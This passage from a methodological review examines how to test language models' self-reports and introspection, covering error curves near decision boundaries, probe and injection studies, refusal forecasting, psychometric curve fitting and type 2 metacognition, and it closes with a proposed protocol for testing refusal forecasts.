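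Two cases with the same flip distance can therefore differ greatly in how often ordinary noise changes the answer. If one flat boundary lies at a distance of 2s, noise of size s crosses it 2.3% of the time. If 50 flat boundaries at right angles to one another all lie at that distance, the noise crosses at least one of them 68% of the time. The experimenter should report the shortest push and also how often pushes of a given size and kind change the answer.

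Refusals again pose the problem that many different texts count as the same answer. Liang and colleagues place the boundary for whole texts where the two most likely outputs are equally probable, and they estimate the gap between them from a limited number of samples. But both outputs could be refusals, in which case crossing the boundary would not change the answer.

To measure the flip distance of a refusal, the experimenter would have to push the activation at the end of the request by several different amounts, sample many responses at each size, and find the size at which the refusal rate crosses one half. With ten sizes and 100 responses for each, that takes 1,000 runs for one request in one direction.

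## Whether the measure and the report concern the same state

An experimenter can accurately measure how far a model's state lies from a boundary and still compare that distance with reports about something else. Asking the model for a report may change the state she measured, so the answer describes a later state. The model may also base its answer on something other than its state, such as the wording of the request.

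### A rating question moves the state it asks about

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small open models to rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. The paper's first version compared these ratings with probe scores for the model's previous response and found a fairly close match. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the probe score explained 12 to 54% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the concept. The revised version, by Martorell and Bianchi, is larger, and its results are much less favourable.

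Martorell and Bianchi used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as noisy neighbours or a rejected application. For each model and concept, they built a probe from responses to opposite instructions, for example to be sad or to be happy. After every turn they copied the conversation, added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was "right now", and recorded the answer. The original conversation continued without the question. The most likely digit hardly varied, so they used the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating.

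They took three probe readings. The first was averaged over the model's last response before the question, and the second was taken at the token where the model began its answer. The third, for comparison, was taken where the model began its next response in the original conversation, in which nobody had asked for a rating.

Across the 32 combinations of model and concept, the score after the question differed from the comparison reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The scores moved about as far and, on average, in the same direction when the researchers instead asked the model to rate the length of its last response.

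| Concept | Shift after a question about the concept | Shift after a question about length | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The shifts are averages over the eight models, in standard deviations of the comparison reading. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one.

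The ratings matched the state after the question better than the state before it. Averaged over the combinations with a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings when applied before the question (13 combinations) and 13.6% when applied after it (19 combinations). Over all 32 combinations, the figures are 1.0% and 8.4%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the first version, because they cover only variation within a conversation and leave out the average change from turn to turn. That change was a warning sign, because between the first turn and the tenth, the wellbeing ratings rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same mismatch.

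The link between the happiness rating and the probe score after the happiness question may be partly trivial, because the model is already preparing a number at that token and the probe may detect the number rather than a mood. But the happiness rating had almost no link (0.07) with the probe score after the question about length, so the rating follows the state produced by its own question and not just any shifted state.

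### Can the model look back?

Adding a question doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens, because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point. The earlier state is therefore still available to the model when it answers. Martorell and Bianchi pushed activations along the probes' directions to test whether the model uses that state.

They first applied the push throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The difference in rating between a downward push and an equal upward one averaged 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other concepts. In two models, they compared these effects with those of pushes in 20 random directions. The probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the 20 for three of the four concepts in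 the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but for only one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then limited the push to certain tokens in the 3-billion-parameter model. Pushing from the question onwards gave 68 to 104% of the full effect. Pushing only during the response before the question hardly changed the rating, although it moved the probe score for that response by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation. Focus was a partial exception, since pushing on everything before the question gave 29% of the full effect. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response raised the link with the earlier state by only 0.05 at most.

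So the ratings depend on the model's activations, but mostly on those that arise after someone asks for a rating. The ratings are also not very specific. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, they were, on average, more strongly associated with another concept's probe than with their own. A model's rating of itself also tended to rise and fall with its rating of the user (an association of 0.27 to 0.38), almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

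All eight models are small by current standards, and they answered one wording of each question without reasoning first. The larger ones were no better at reporting the earlier state, but that is weak evidence about models with far more than 27 billion parameters. Also, a probe trained on sad and happy responses may measure the tone of the text rather than a state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi accept this, but argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure of the state.

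### How the shift distorts an error curve

Suppose an experimenter measures how far a model's wellbeing score is from its usual median, then asks the model whether the score is above that median. Suppose the model's answer is always correct about its state after the question. The question lowers the scores by 2.8 standard deviations and, in the typical combination of model and concept, shrinks their spread to about a fifth. Nearly every score is then below the old median, so the model almost always answers "below". If the experimenter plots these answers against the earlier distances, nearly every case that started above the median counts as an error, and an accurate model appears to have a severe systematic bias.

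She could correct for this by moving the boundary to the median of the later scores. But the question also changes the order of the cases. Averaged over the models, the wellbeing scores after the question correlated at only 0.17 with the comparison reading, while scores from the start of the previous response correlated at 0.58.

If the scores are normally distributed and the earlier and later ones have a correlation of 0.17, a perfect report on the later state will be wrong about the earlier one in 45% of cases. The error rate is 50% at the boundary, 43% at a distance of one standard deviation and 37% at two. With a few hundred cases, the experimenter could easily mistake this small decline for noise that is the same at every distance.

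### When to measure the distance

When to measure the model's state depends on what the question is about. If it is about the model's last response, the experimenter should measure the activations at that response's tokens. If it asks about "right now", the state just before the model answers is arguably the correct one, but she should then check that her probe isn't just picking up the answer the model is about to give. Measuring at both points, and again after an unrelated question in the same format, would show how much of the shift between them comes from asking for a number.

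The timing is simpler in Ji-An and colleagues' neurofeedback task, because each question concerns the activations at a particular sentence. The model processes that sentence before it produces the label, so the label can't change those activations.

When a model forecasts whether it would refuse a request, the forecast is about its state in a run where it is given the request without being asked for a forecast. The experimenter should therefore measure the refusal rate, probe distance or flip distance on the request alone. If she measures them on the prompt that asks "Would you refuse this?", she may get the distance for a different decision.

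### An outsider also makes most errors near the boundary

Even when the experimenter measures the right state at the right time, clustered errors don't show that the report draws on that state. Suppose a request's signed distance from the refusal boundary is the sum of two parts: how harmful the request looks to any reader, and a quirk of this model. An outsider who sees only the prompt predicts refusal whenever the request looks harmful enough.

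If the quirks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.25, and the requests are spread evenly in how harmful they look, the outsider is wrong with probability Φ(−|x|/1.25). The noisy reporter who made about 100 errors in 1,000 cases has the same error curve, but the outsider has no access to the model.

The experimenter therefore needs to compare the model's error curve with an outsider's. The next table uses an assumed σ of 0.5 for the model's own reports.

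| Distance from the boundary | Outsider's error rate (σ = 1.25) | Model's error rate (σ = 0.5) | Model's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 16% | 19 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.3% | 19 |
| 2 | 5.5% | under 0.01% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 0.8 |

The model has no advantage over the outsider at the boundary, and almost none far from it, where the outsider is nearly always right too. The advantage peaks at about 21 points, at a distance of roughly 0.74. An experimenter who tested only the most ambiguous requests, or only the clearest ones, could miss real self-knowledge.

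Gondil didn't test an outside predictor, so the lower accuracy on requests with mixed records isn't evidence for or against self-access. The data may already allow this test, because all four models made forecasts for the same 300 requests, and one model's forecasts could serve as an outsider's predictions of another's behaviour. How hard a request is to forecast seems to depend partly on the model. The two Claude models forecast their responses to requests about hate speech with 98.9 to 100% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 had its lowest accuracy on that topic, at 82.2%.

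### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. The task was, for example, to predict whether a model's reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The researchers trained the outside model on examples of the other model's behaviour, so that it could learn any general facts that the other model had learned about itself in training.

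When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with further training, it still predicted its new behaviour accurately. It had an advantage over the outsider on simple tasks, but the researchers couldn't produce one on more complex tasks or on questions unlike those in the training.

The model's self-predicted rates also matched its actual rates fairly well, and better than the other model's predictions did. For questions about nearness, this match matters more than average accuracy, because it means the model predicts a close call when its behaviour is one. An outsider who judged only by a request's wording could not know which requests are close calls for this particular model.

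A possible explanation, simpler than introspection, is that the model works through the hypothetical prompt internally, arrives at the reply it would give, and reports a property of that reply. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with such self-simulation. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the related point that a model can pass tests like theirs in ways that look quite different from introspection as people usually think of it.

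A model can forecast its refusals accurately just by simulating its own decision. Self-simulation would also explain why the errors cluster near the boundary, since small changes can easily flip the simulated decision in the same cases as the real one. An experimenter who only wants reliable forecasts of refusal needn't rule out self-simulation. She would need to if she wanted to conclude that the model monitors its own states, or that it could answer questions about a present activation that has no effect on the reply.

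### What a correct report can be tracking

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and it must come from a representation that is *about* another representation in the model. They accept that self-simulation meets the first condition, but not the second.

To show why accuracy can't establish the second condition, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as such. If the activations were noisy, its errors would also be most common near the threshold, so an error curve can't establish the second condition either.

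Their critique covers the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The text is the same with or without the injection, so someone who reads only the text can't tell better than chance whether there was one. But an injection also puts the model in an unusual state, and a model that detected only that its state was unusual would give the same answers as one that detected the injected thought.

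Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections or unusual states in general by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reported many real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, but they also often reported one when only the prompt had changed. Even when they had the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Their reports may therefore have changed at the boundary between usual and unusual states, while the researchers scored them against the boundary between injected and untouched ones.

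Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder to pass in this way. They marked ten tokens in a fixed text, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model which token they had changed. Chance accuracy on the injected trials was 10%.

| Model | Correct token named after an injection | "None" answered without an injection |
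|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These results probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below chance, so the models weren't simply detecting a large change.

The researchers also traced the reports to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it named. Zou and colleagues think anomaly detection gives a model introspective access to a change inside itself, provided the change doesn't simply push the model towards a particular answer.

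Neither study gives an error curve, because both teams chose the injection strength at which the models did best. Varying the strength would give a natural measure of distance from the boundary between injected and untouched activations, although all the injected cases would be on the same side of it.

### Reports about temperature

The model doesn't receive the sampling temperature as an input, so it can detect the temperature only from the tokens the software has already drawn. Temperature is therefore not an ideal subject for an error curve, even though its value is known.

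In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They requested a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one in any style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1.

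Models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature, so someone who knew only the prompt could have predicted most of these reports.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared each model's report with judgments by the same model in a separate run and by the other three models. These judges saw the prompt and the finished sentence. Neither the reports nor the judgments did better than chance, and the reports were no more accurate than the other models' judgments.

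Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that introspection should give more reliable information than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. They compare the earlier, weaker definition to a case where someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever without having introspected.

The second experiment can't show whether errors cluster near a boundary, because it used only sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards. That leaves out nine of the 21 settings, including everything near the midpoint of 1. The first experiment covers the middle of the range, so its data could be used instead. But the prompt didn't define "high", so a model that set the threshold at 0.7 would appear biased to an experimenter who set it at 1.

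A full range of temperatures probably wouldn't have revealed clustering anyway, because reports that are already at chance far from the boundary can't get much worse near it.

### Do the decision and the report share a computation?

Comparisons with outsiders use only what the models write. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) proposes looking inside the network to test whether the parts that produce a decision also produce the report about it.

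The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five features, such as price and noise. The model learned only from examples of the characters' choices and was never trained to state the weights. In a separate context, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

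The model's choices matched the characters' true weights well before its reports matched its choices. At training step 1,000, the weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then used the two versions of the model to create 32 matched pairs. For each pair, they added a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, to each version and taught both the same new character from the same data. Both members of the pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its weights accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports. They measured the overlap as the cosine similarity between these two lists of contributions.

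The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choices also peaked there in the accurate group, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate group. The researchers suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough for the layers that put things into words to use them.

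As a causal check, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components to recover the same share of that effect.

The measure separates groups much better than individual models. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10, so if the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would have more overlap than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues treat high overlap as good evidence that a report is accurate, but they don't treat low overlap as strong evidence that it's inaccurate. They point out that an accurate model with low overlap might be giving correct answers that don't come from its decision process.

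For self-reports about refusal, this test could help where the error curve can't. A forecast based on how harmful the prompt looks and one based on the model's own refusal decision can produce the same clustered errors, but the second should share more components with the decision. But both forecasts and the decision start with reading the same request, so some components would overlap in any case. Atkinson and colleagues limited this problem by measuring only the adapter, which mainly had to store one character's preferences, whereas a model's ordinary tendency to refuse isn't stored separately.

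Their experiment could also provide an error curve, showing how often reports have the wrong sign at different distances from the boundary. Each weight has a boundary at zero, between liking more of a feature and liking less of it. If a character's weight for price is −60 and the model reports +40, the report has the wrong sign even though the weight is far from the boundary. If the weight for noise is −3 and the model reports +2, a small error was enough to change the sign. With five weights for each of 100 characters, an experimenter could compare 500 weights with the model's reports and check whether wrong signs become more common near zero, both before and after accurate reporting emerges. She would need more choices per character, because the researchers inferred each set of five weights from only 16, which is too few to be sure of the sign of a small weight.

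## Fitting the error curve and avoiding false results

Once an experimenter has a signed distance and some reports for each case, she can fit an S-shaped curve to the rate of "yes" answers at each distance. Perception researchers call this curve a psychometric function and use it, for example, to describe how often a person hears a tone as it gets louder.

### Four parameters

A common version of the curve is

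P(yes) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((x − s)/σ)

where x is the signed distance. The midpoint s is the distance at which the report switches from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". The width σ determines how gradual the switch is, and the slope at the midpoint is proportional to 1/σ. The lapse rate λ is the share of "no" answers far out on the positive side, where there should be no doubt. The floor γ is the share of "yes" answers far out on the negative side.

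The three error patterns correspond to different parameters:

- Uniform noise makes γ and λ equal and greater than zero.
- Systematic bias moves s away from zero.
- Error clustering makes σ greater than zero. If a report counts as too easily wrong when its error rate is above 5%, the margin for error extends 1.64σ to each side of the boundary.

If γ and λ differ, the reports are biased towards one answer at every distance, as they were for many of the models Dong and colleagues tested.

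The usual way to fit the curve is to find the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. The software adds ln P(yes) for every "yes" and ln(1 − P(yes)) for every "no", and finds the parameter values that maximize this total, called the log-likelihood. Because the curve describes the reports themselves, the experimenter doesn't have to score each one against a single run, and the max(p, 1 − p) ceiling on forecasts doesn't distort the fit.

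### Comparing fits

The experimenter can test for a pattern by fitting the curve with and without the relevant parameter. The table shows the approximate log-likelihoods for the three reporters in the 1,000-case example. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Reporter | Equal lapses only | Width only | All four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (10%) | −325 | −408 | −325 |
| Systematic bias (shift of +1) | −325 | −177 | 0 |
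| Error clustering (σ = 1.25) | −325 | −226 | −226 |

All three fits with equal lapses have the same log-likelihood because each reporter made 100 errors. The fits with only a width are more misleading. The reporter with uniform noise gets an estimated σ of 2.4, about twice that of the reporter whose errors do cluster. The biased reporter gets an estimated σ of 0.95, although its answers contain no randomness. An experimenter who leaves out the lapse rate or the midpoint can therefore find clustering that isn't there.

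Even one careless answer can widen the whole fitted curve. A curve that makes no allowance for lapses assigns a probability of only 0.003% to a wrong answer 4σ from the boundary, so the software widens the curve to make that answer less improbable.

Adding a parameter never makes the best fit worse. A common rule is to accept one extra parameter if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, which corresponds to a 5% significance test. The rule is unreliable for lapses and widths, because neither can be negative. It is safer to simulate 1,000 data sets from the simpler fit, fit both curves to each, and count how often the gain is at least as large as in the real data.

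Estimating the lapse rate also requires many cases far from the boundary. Even if 300 independent reports are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the lapse rate is still 1%.

### Noise in the distance

Suppose the measured distance equals the true distance plus a normal error with standard deviation τ. In the 1,000-case example, let τ be 2. A case with a measured distance of zero is then usually not on the boundary, and a report about it is more likely to be right. If the experimenter knows the correct answers from another source, the error rate at a measured distance of zero is

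(1/π) arctan(σ/τ)

With σ = 1.25 and τ = 2, this is about 18%, compared with 50% when the distances are exact.

If she also uses the noisy distance to decide which answers are correct, the opposite happens. Even a perfect reporter seems to make errors near the boundary, because the measurement puts some cases on the wrong side of it.

| Distance, on either side | Noisy reporter, exact distances | Noisy reporter, τ = 2 | Perfect reporter, τ = 2, scored by the measured side |
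|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 21% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% | 8% |

With a few hundred cases, the third column would be hard to tell from uniform noise, but the fourth would look like clear evidence of clustering.

The curve of "yes" answers has the second problem because its horizontal axis is the measured distance. Away from the ends of the range, the curve's width becomes √(σ² + τ²), which is 2.4 for the noisy reporter and 2 for the perfect one. The experimenter therefore needs to know τ to estimate σ.

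She can estimate τ by measuring every case twice, in separate runs, and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. The correlation between the two sets of measurements, which shows how reliable they are, would be about 0.68 in this example. That is low enough to reduce a 50% peak to 18%, though it may look respectable. Averaging four measurements would halve τ and raise the error rate at a measured distance of zero to 29%, and averaging 16 would raise it to 38%.

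### Using the same runs twice

Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 requests in 70% of runs and always forecasts refusal. Its forecasts are wrong in 30% of runs for every request, so its errors don't cluster. If an experimenter runs each request ten times, about 103 requests will by chance have five refusals and about 121 will have nine. If she scores the forecasts on those same runs, the error rate is 50% for the first group and 10% for the second. Errors seem to cluster near the boundary, but only because she calculated the distance and the error rate from the same refusals. With new runs, both groups would have an error rate of about 30%.

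She can avoid this by using one set of runs to select the requests, another to measure their distances, and, if she needs to score the forecasts, a third for scoring. The same applies to the choice of layer, probe, temperature or definition of refusal. If she tries twenty layers and keeps the one with the sharpest peak, she needs new requests to test whether the peak is real.

### Bins and mixed topics

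Many researchers bin cases by distance and plot the error rate in each bin, but wide bins can hide a peak. If σ is 0.5, the error rate is 50% at the boundary but averages only 10% over a bin from −2 to +2.

Bins with equal numbers of cases are widest where cases are scarce, which for refusals is often near the boundary. Bins of equal width avoid this but may contain too few cases near the boundary to estimate the error rate reliably. If the true error rate is 10%, a bin of five cases has an 8% chance of showing an error rate of 40% or more.

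Cacioli found that switching from equal-width to equal-count bins changed the estimated sensitivity of Mistral 7B by 0.45 on average, and that of the other two models by 0.06 and 0.01. Cacioli attributes Mistral's large change to nearly empty bins at low temperatures. For an error curve, the best approach is to fit the individual reports and use bins only for the plot.

Mixing topics can create a false peak in the error curve, for example if most requests near the boundary are about copyright and the model's reports on copyright are worse at every distance. The experimenter needs both near and far cases in every topic, and a separate midpoint and lapse rate for each topic.

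### Two studies with known distances

Two studies from 2026 avoid noise in the distance by setting it in advance. Both test language models on facts about the world, not on self-reports, so only their methods are useful here.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded beams and spinning disks. Each beam collapses at a certain load, and each disk bursts at a certain speed. They calculated these limits with two independent methods, then set the load or speed in each problem at a chosen percentage above or below the limit. A model should solve the problems below the limit and reject those above it.

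Three models each rejected at least 69 of 70 impossible problems, including nearly all of those only 0.01% beyond the limit. The models' switching points were therefore too close to the boundary for the test to measure.

Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clear step on a set of beams with closely spaced loads. It rejected none of the six beams at +0.03% and all six at +0.1%. It rejected none of the 30 possible beams. On this set, it behaved like a reporter with a very small systematic bias. When Yang and Wang fitted a curve with an offset and a width across both signs, the width shrank to the smallest value they allowed, and any offset between 0.03% and 0.1% fitted equally well. Locating the step more precisely would require testing loads between those two values.

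Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although some loads were 30% over the limit. The estimated lapse rate was 75%, but the interval ran from 0 to 100%, because either frequent lapses or a midpoint beyond the largest margin tested could explain the data. When asked separately for the limit, the model answered to within about 0.014%, so imprecise calculation doesn't explain the misses.

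Opus 5's error rate depended on the form of the question. It accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when asked for a full solution, but rejected all 40, with no false alarms, when Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible. A high error rate far from the boundary may therefore reflect how a model handles one kind of request rather than what it can judge, so a self-report study should try more than one form of question.

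Some of the study's other results show why pooled rates need care:

- Fable 5.1's estimated lapse rate on beams was 4% on the closely spaced set but 17% when the researchers pooled three sets of problems.
- Gemini 4 Argon failed to reject 17 of 20 impossible beams, but in 15 of these cases it gave no answer, mostly because it ran out of time. Its estimated lapse rate of 63% therefore says little about its judgment.
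- Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 impossible disks in one round and eight in a repeat, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Independent coin tosses would have agreed on about nine.

Even a calculated boundary depends on assumptions. The main problems didn't specify whether the stated dimensions were exact. If a model treated them as rounded, any beam labeled impossible but within 3% of the limit could have been possible.

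In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The signed distance from the boundary is the logarithm of the ratio of the two quantities, here −0.04. They divided 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins of 277 or 278 each, with narrower bins near zero. With that many comparisons per bin, the standard error of an error rate is at most 3 percentage points. Accuracy was high far from the boundary and fell sharply close to it.

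The errors near the boundary were systematic. For metric lengths within 0.2 of the boundary, two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variation in how strongly one Qwen model preferred one answer over the other. The true distance explained only 2%. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so a model that relies on these cues gets conflicting signals near the boundary.

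A self-report could have the same fault. A model might predict refusal because a request contains an alarming word, and it would then be wrong mainly when the wording and the content suggest different answers. Repeating the question would show whether the model gets the same cases wrong every time. The experimenter could also fit separate curves for requests with and without such words. If the words were responsible, the curves would have different midpoints, and each might be steeper than the pooled curve.

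### Confidence and type 2 analysis

Many studies of self-knowledge measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which psychologists call type 2 sensitivity. These studies don't measure distance to the boundary. The ordinary d′ measures type 1 sensitivity.

A type 2 curve plots the share of correct answers that have high confidence against the share of wrong answers that do, for each threshold of "high confidence". The area under the curve is an AUROC, which researchers also use to judge semantic entropy.

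This area depends partly on d′, because an easier task usually produces more informative evidence about whether an answer is right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) therefore recommends meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the information used to produce the answers.

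Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three binary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Each estimate used 10,000 to 20,000 trials. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The area under the type 2 curve correlated with d′ at 0.9, and it sometimes gave a different ranking from the M-ratio. For example, Mistral on one task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on another, but a smaller area.

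They also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 then became much more biased against that answer, with a criterion more than 0.6 from zero in all three tasks. A warning in a self-report prompt could similarly move the midpoint of an error curve.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applies type 2 analysis to a self-report. The researchers asked models factual questions and, in a separate context, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" matched its performance 90.7% of the time, the highest rate among the three commercial models tested. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always saying "yes". Its type 2 d′ was 0.68, lower than GPT-5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95.

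Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, which open-ended questions don't offer. Some researchers use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories and calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that this pushes the M-ratio towards 1 whatever the model does, because both numbers come from the same table. Cacioli instead measures by what percentage knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. Across four small open models, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30% on one set of questions.

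An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that ranking models by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by how informative their confidence was. This pattern disappeared after Cacioli corrected the automatic scorer, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because some models wrote longer answers. On a second set of questions, the correlation between the two rankings was zero. An automatic judge of refusals could produce a similar false result if it made more mistakes on long responses and long responses were more common near the boundary.

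Confidence ratings can also be too coarse to replace a distance. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings. Dai and Wang report higher M-ratios with a scale from 0 to 20. However, they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection applies to that comparison.

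Even with ideal ratings, a single type 2 score can't replace the error curve. Suppose each reporter in the 1,000-case example gives a confidence equal to the distance between its reading and its own switching point. The area under the type 2 curve is then 0.50 for uniform noise, about 0.88 for error clustering and 0.94 for systematic bias. The score separates uniform noise from clustering, which d′ and c don't. But it is high for both clustering and bias, because both produce errors with low confidence. Only the signed curve shows that the clustered errors fall on both sides of the boundary and the biased ones on one side.

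### A protocol for self-reports about refusal

The following design tests whether errors in a model's forecasts of its own refusals cluster near the boundary, defined as a refusal rate of one half. Distance from the boundary is the log-odds of refusal, ln[(k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)] for k refusals in n runs. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the distance finite when the model refuses in every run or in none.

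1. **Fix the question.** Ask "Would you refuse this request in most runs?" and, separately, "Would you comply with this request in most runs?". Decide whether partial answers count as refusals and put that definition in both questions. Keep the model version, system prompt and temperature the same throughout. Write down the planned comparisons before collecting data.

2. **Write graded requests.** Few ordinary requests are near the boundary, so write 200 series of ten requests, 40 series in each of five topics. Each series should run from a request the model will clearly grant to one it will clearly refuse. Run all 2,000 requests ten times. Select 600 with mixed results, spread as evenly as possible over refusal rates and topics. Add 300 that the model always refused and 300 that it always granted. Don't use these runs again.

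3. **Measure the distance.** Run each of the 1,200 selected requests 100 more times, in two blocks of 50, without asking for a forecast. Use the difference between the blocks to estimate the measurement noise. With 100 runs, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at a refusal rate of 50% and 0.33 at 90%.

4. **Check the judge.** Label 100 responses per topic by hand, including long and partial ones, and compare them with the automatic labels. If the judge's error rate differs between topics or between short and long responses, correct it before going on.

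5. **Collect the reports.** Ask for 20 forecasts per request, ten with each question, every one in a new conversation. Recode the answers about complying so that "yes" always means refusal. Record missing or unclear answers separately. Ask another model to forecast the first model's behaviour on the same requests, since an outsider's errors can cluster too.

6. **Fit the curve.** Fit all four parameters to the individual forecasts and include the measurement noise in the model. Allow different midpoints and lapse rates for each topic and question. To get confidence intervals, resample whole series 1,000 times, because neither the requests in a series nor repeated forecasts about one request are independent. If the 600 mixed requests were independent and evenly spread from −4 to +4, with one forecast each and σ = 1.25, the standard errors of the midpoint and width would both be about 0.1.

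7. **Compare the fits.** Refit the curve with the midpoint fixed at zero, then with no lapses, then with no width beyond the measurement noise. Use simulated data to judge each loss of fit. If the midpoint shifts towards "yes" for both questions before recoding, the model prefers that answer regardless of what it predicts about refusal.

8. **Run two checks on the width.** First, treat the majority result in one block of 50 runs as if it were a forecast, and plot it against the distance from the other block. Any clustering in this plot comes from sampling alone. Second, compare the estimated σ with 1.7. A model that forecasts by simulating a single run would say "yes" at its actual refusal rate, which gives a curve of about that width on the log-odds scale.

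9. **Repeat with a second distance.** For an open model, use the distance from a probe trained on other series. For a closed one, use the refusal rate over ten new paraphrases of each request. Conclude that errors cluster only if the width remains clearly above zero with both measures and in most topics.

Without the second distance, this takes about 188,000 runs: 20,000 to select requests, 120,000 to measure distance and 24,000 forecasts from each of the two models. A smaller version could use 200 mixed requests and 100 clear ones, with 50 runs and four forecasts per request. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the midpoint would be about 0.17. Even if every forecast about the 100 clear requests were right, the upper bound on the overall lapse rate would be about 3%. The smaller version could therefore detect a wide margin or a large bias, but not rare lapses.
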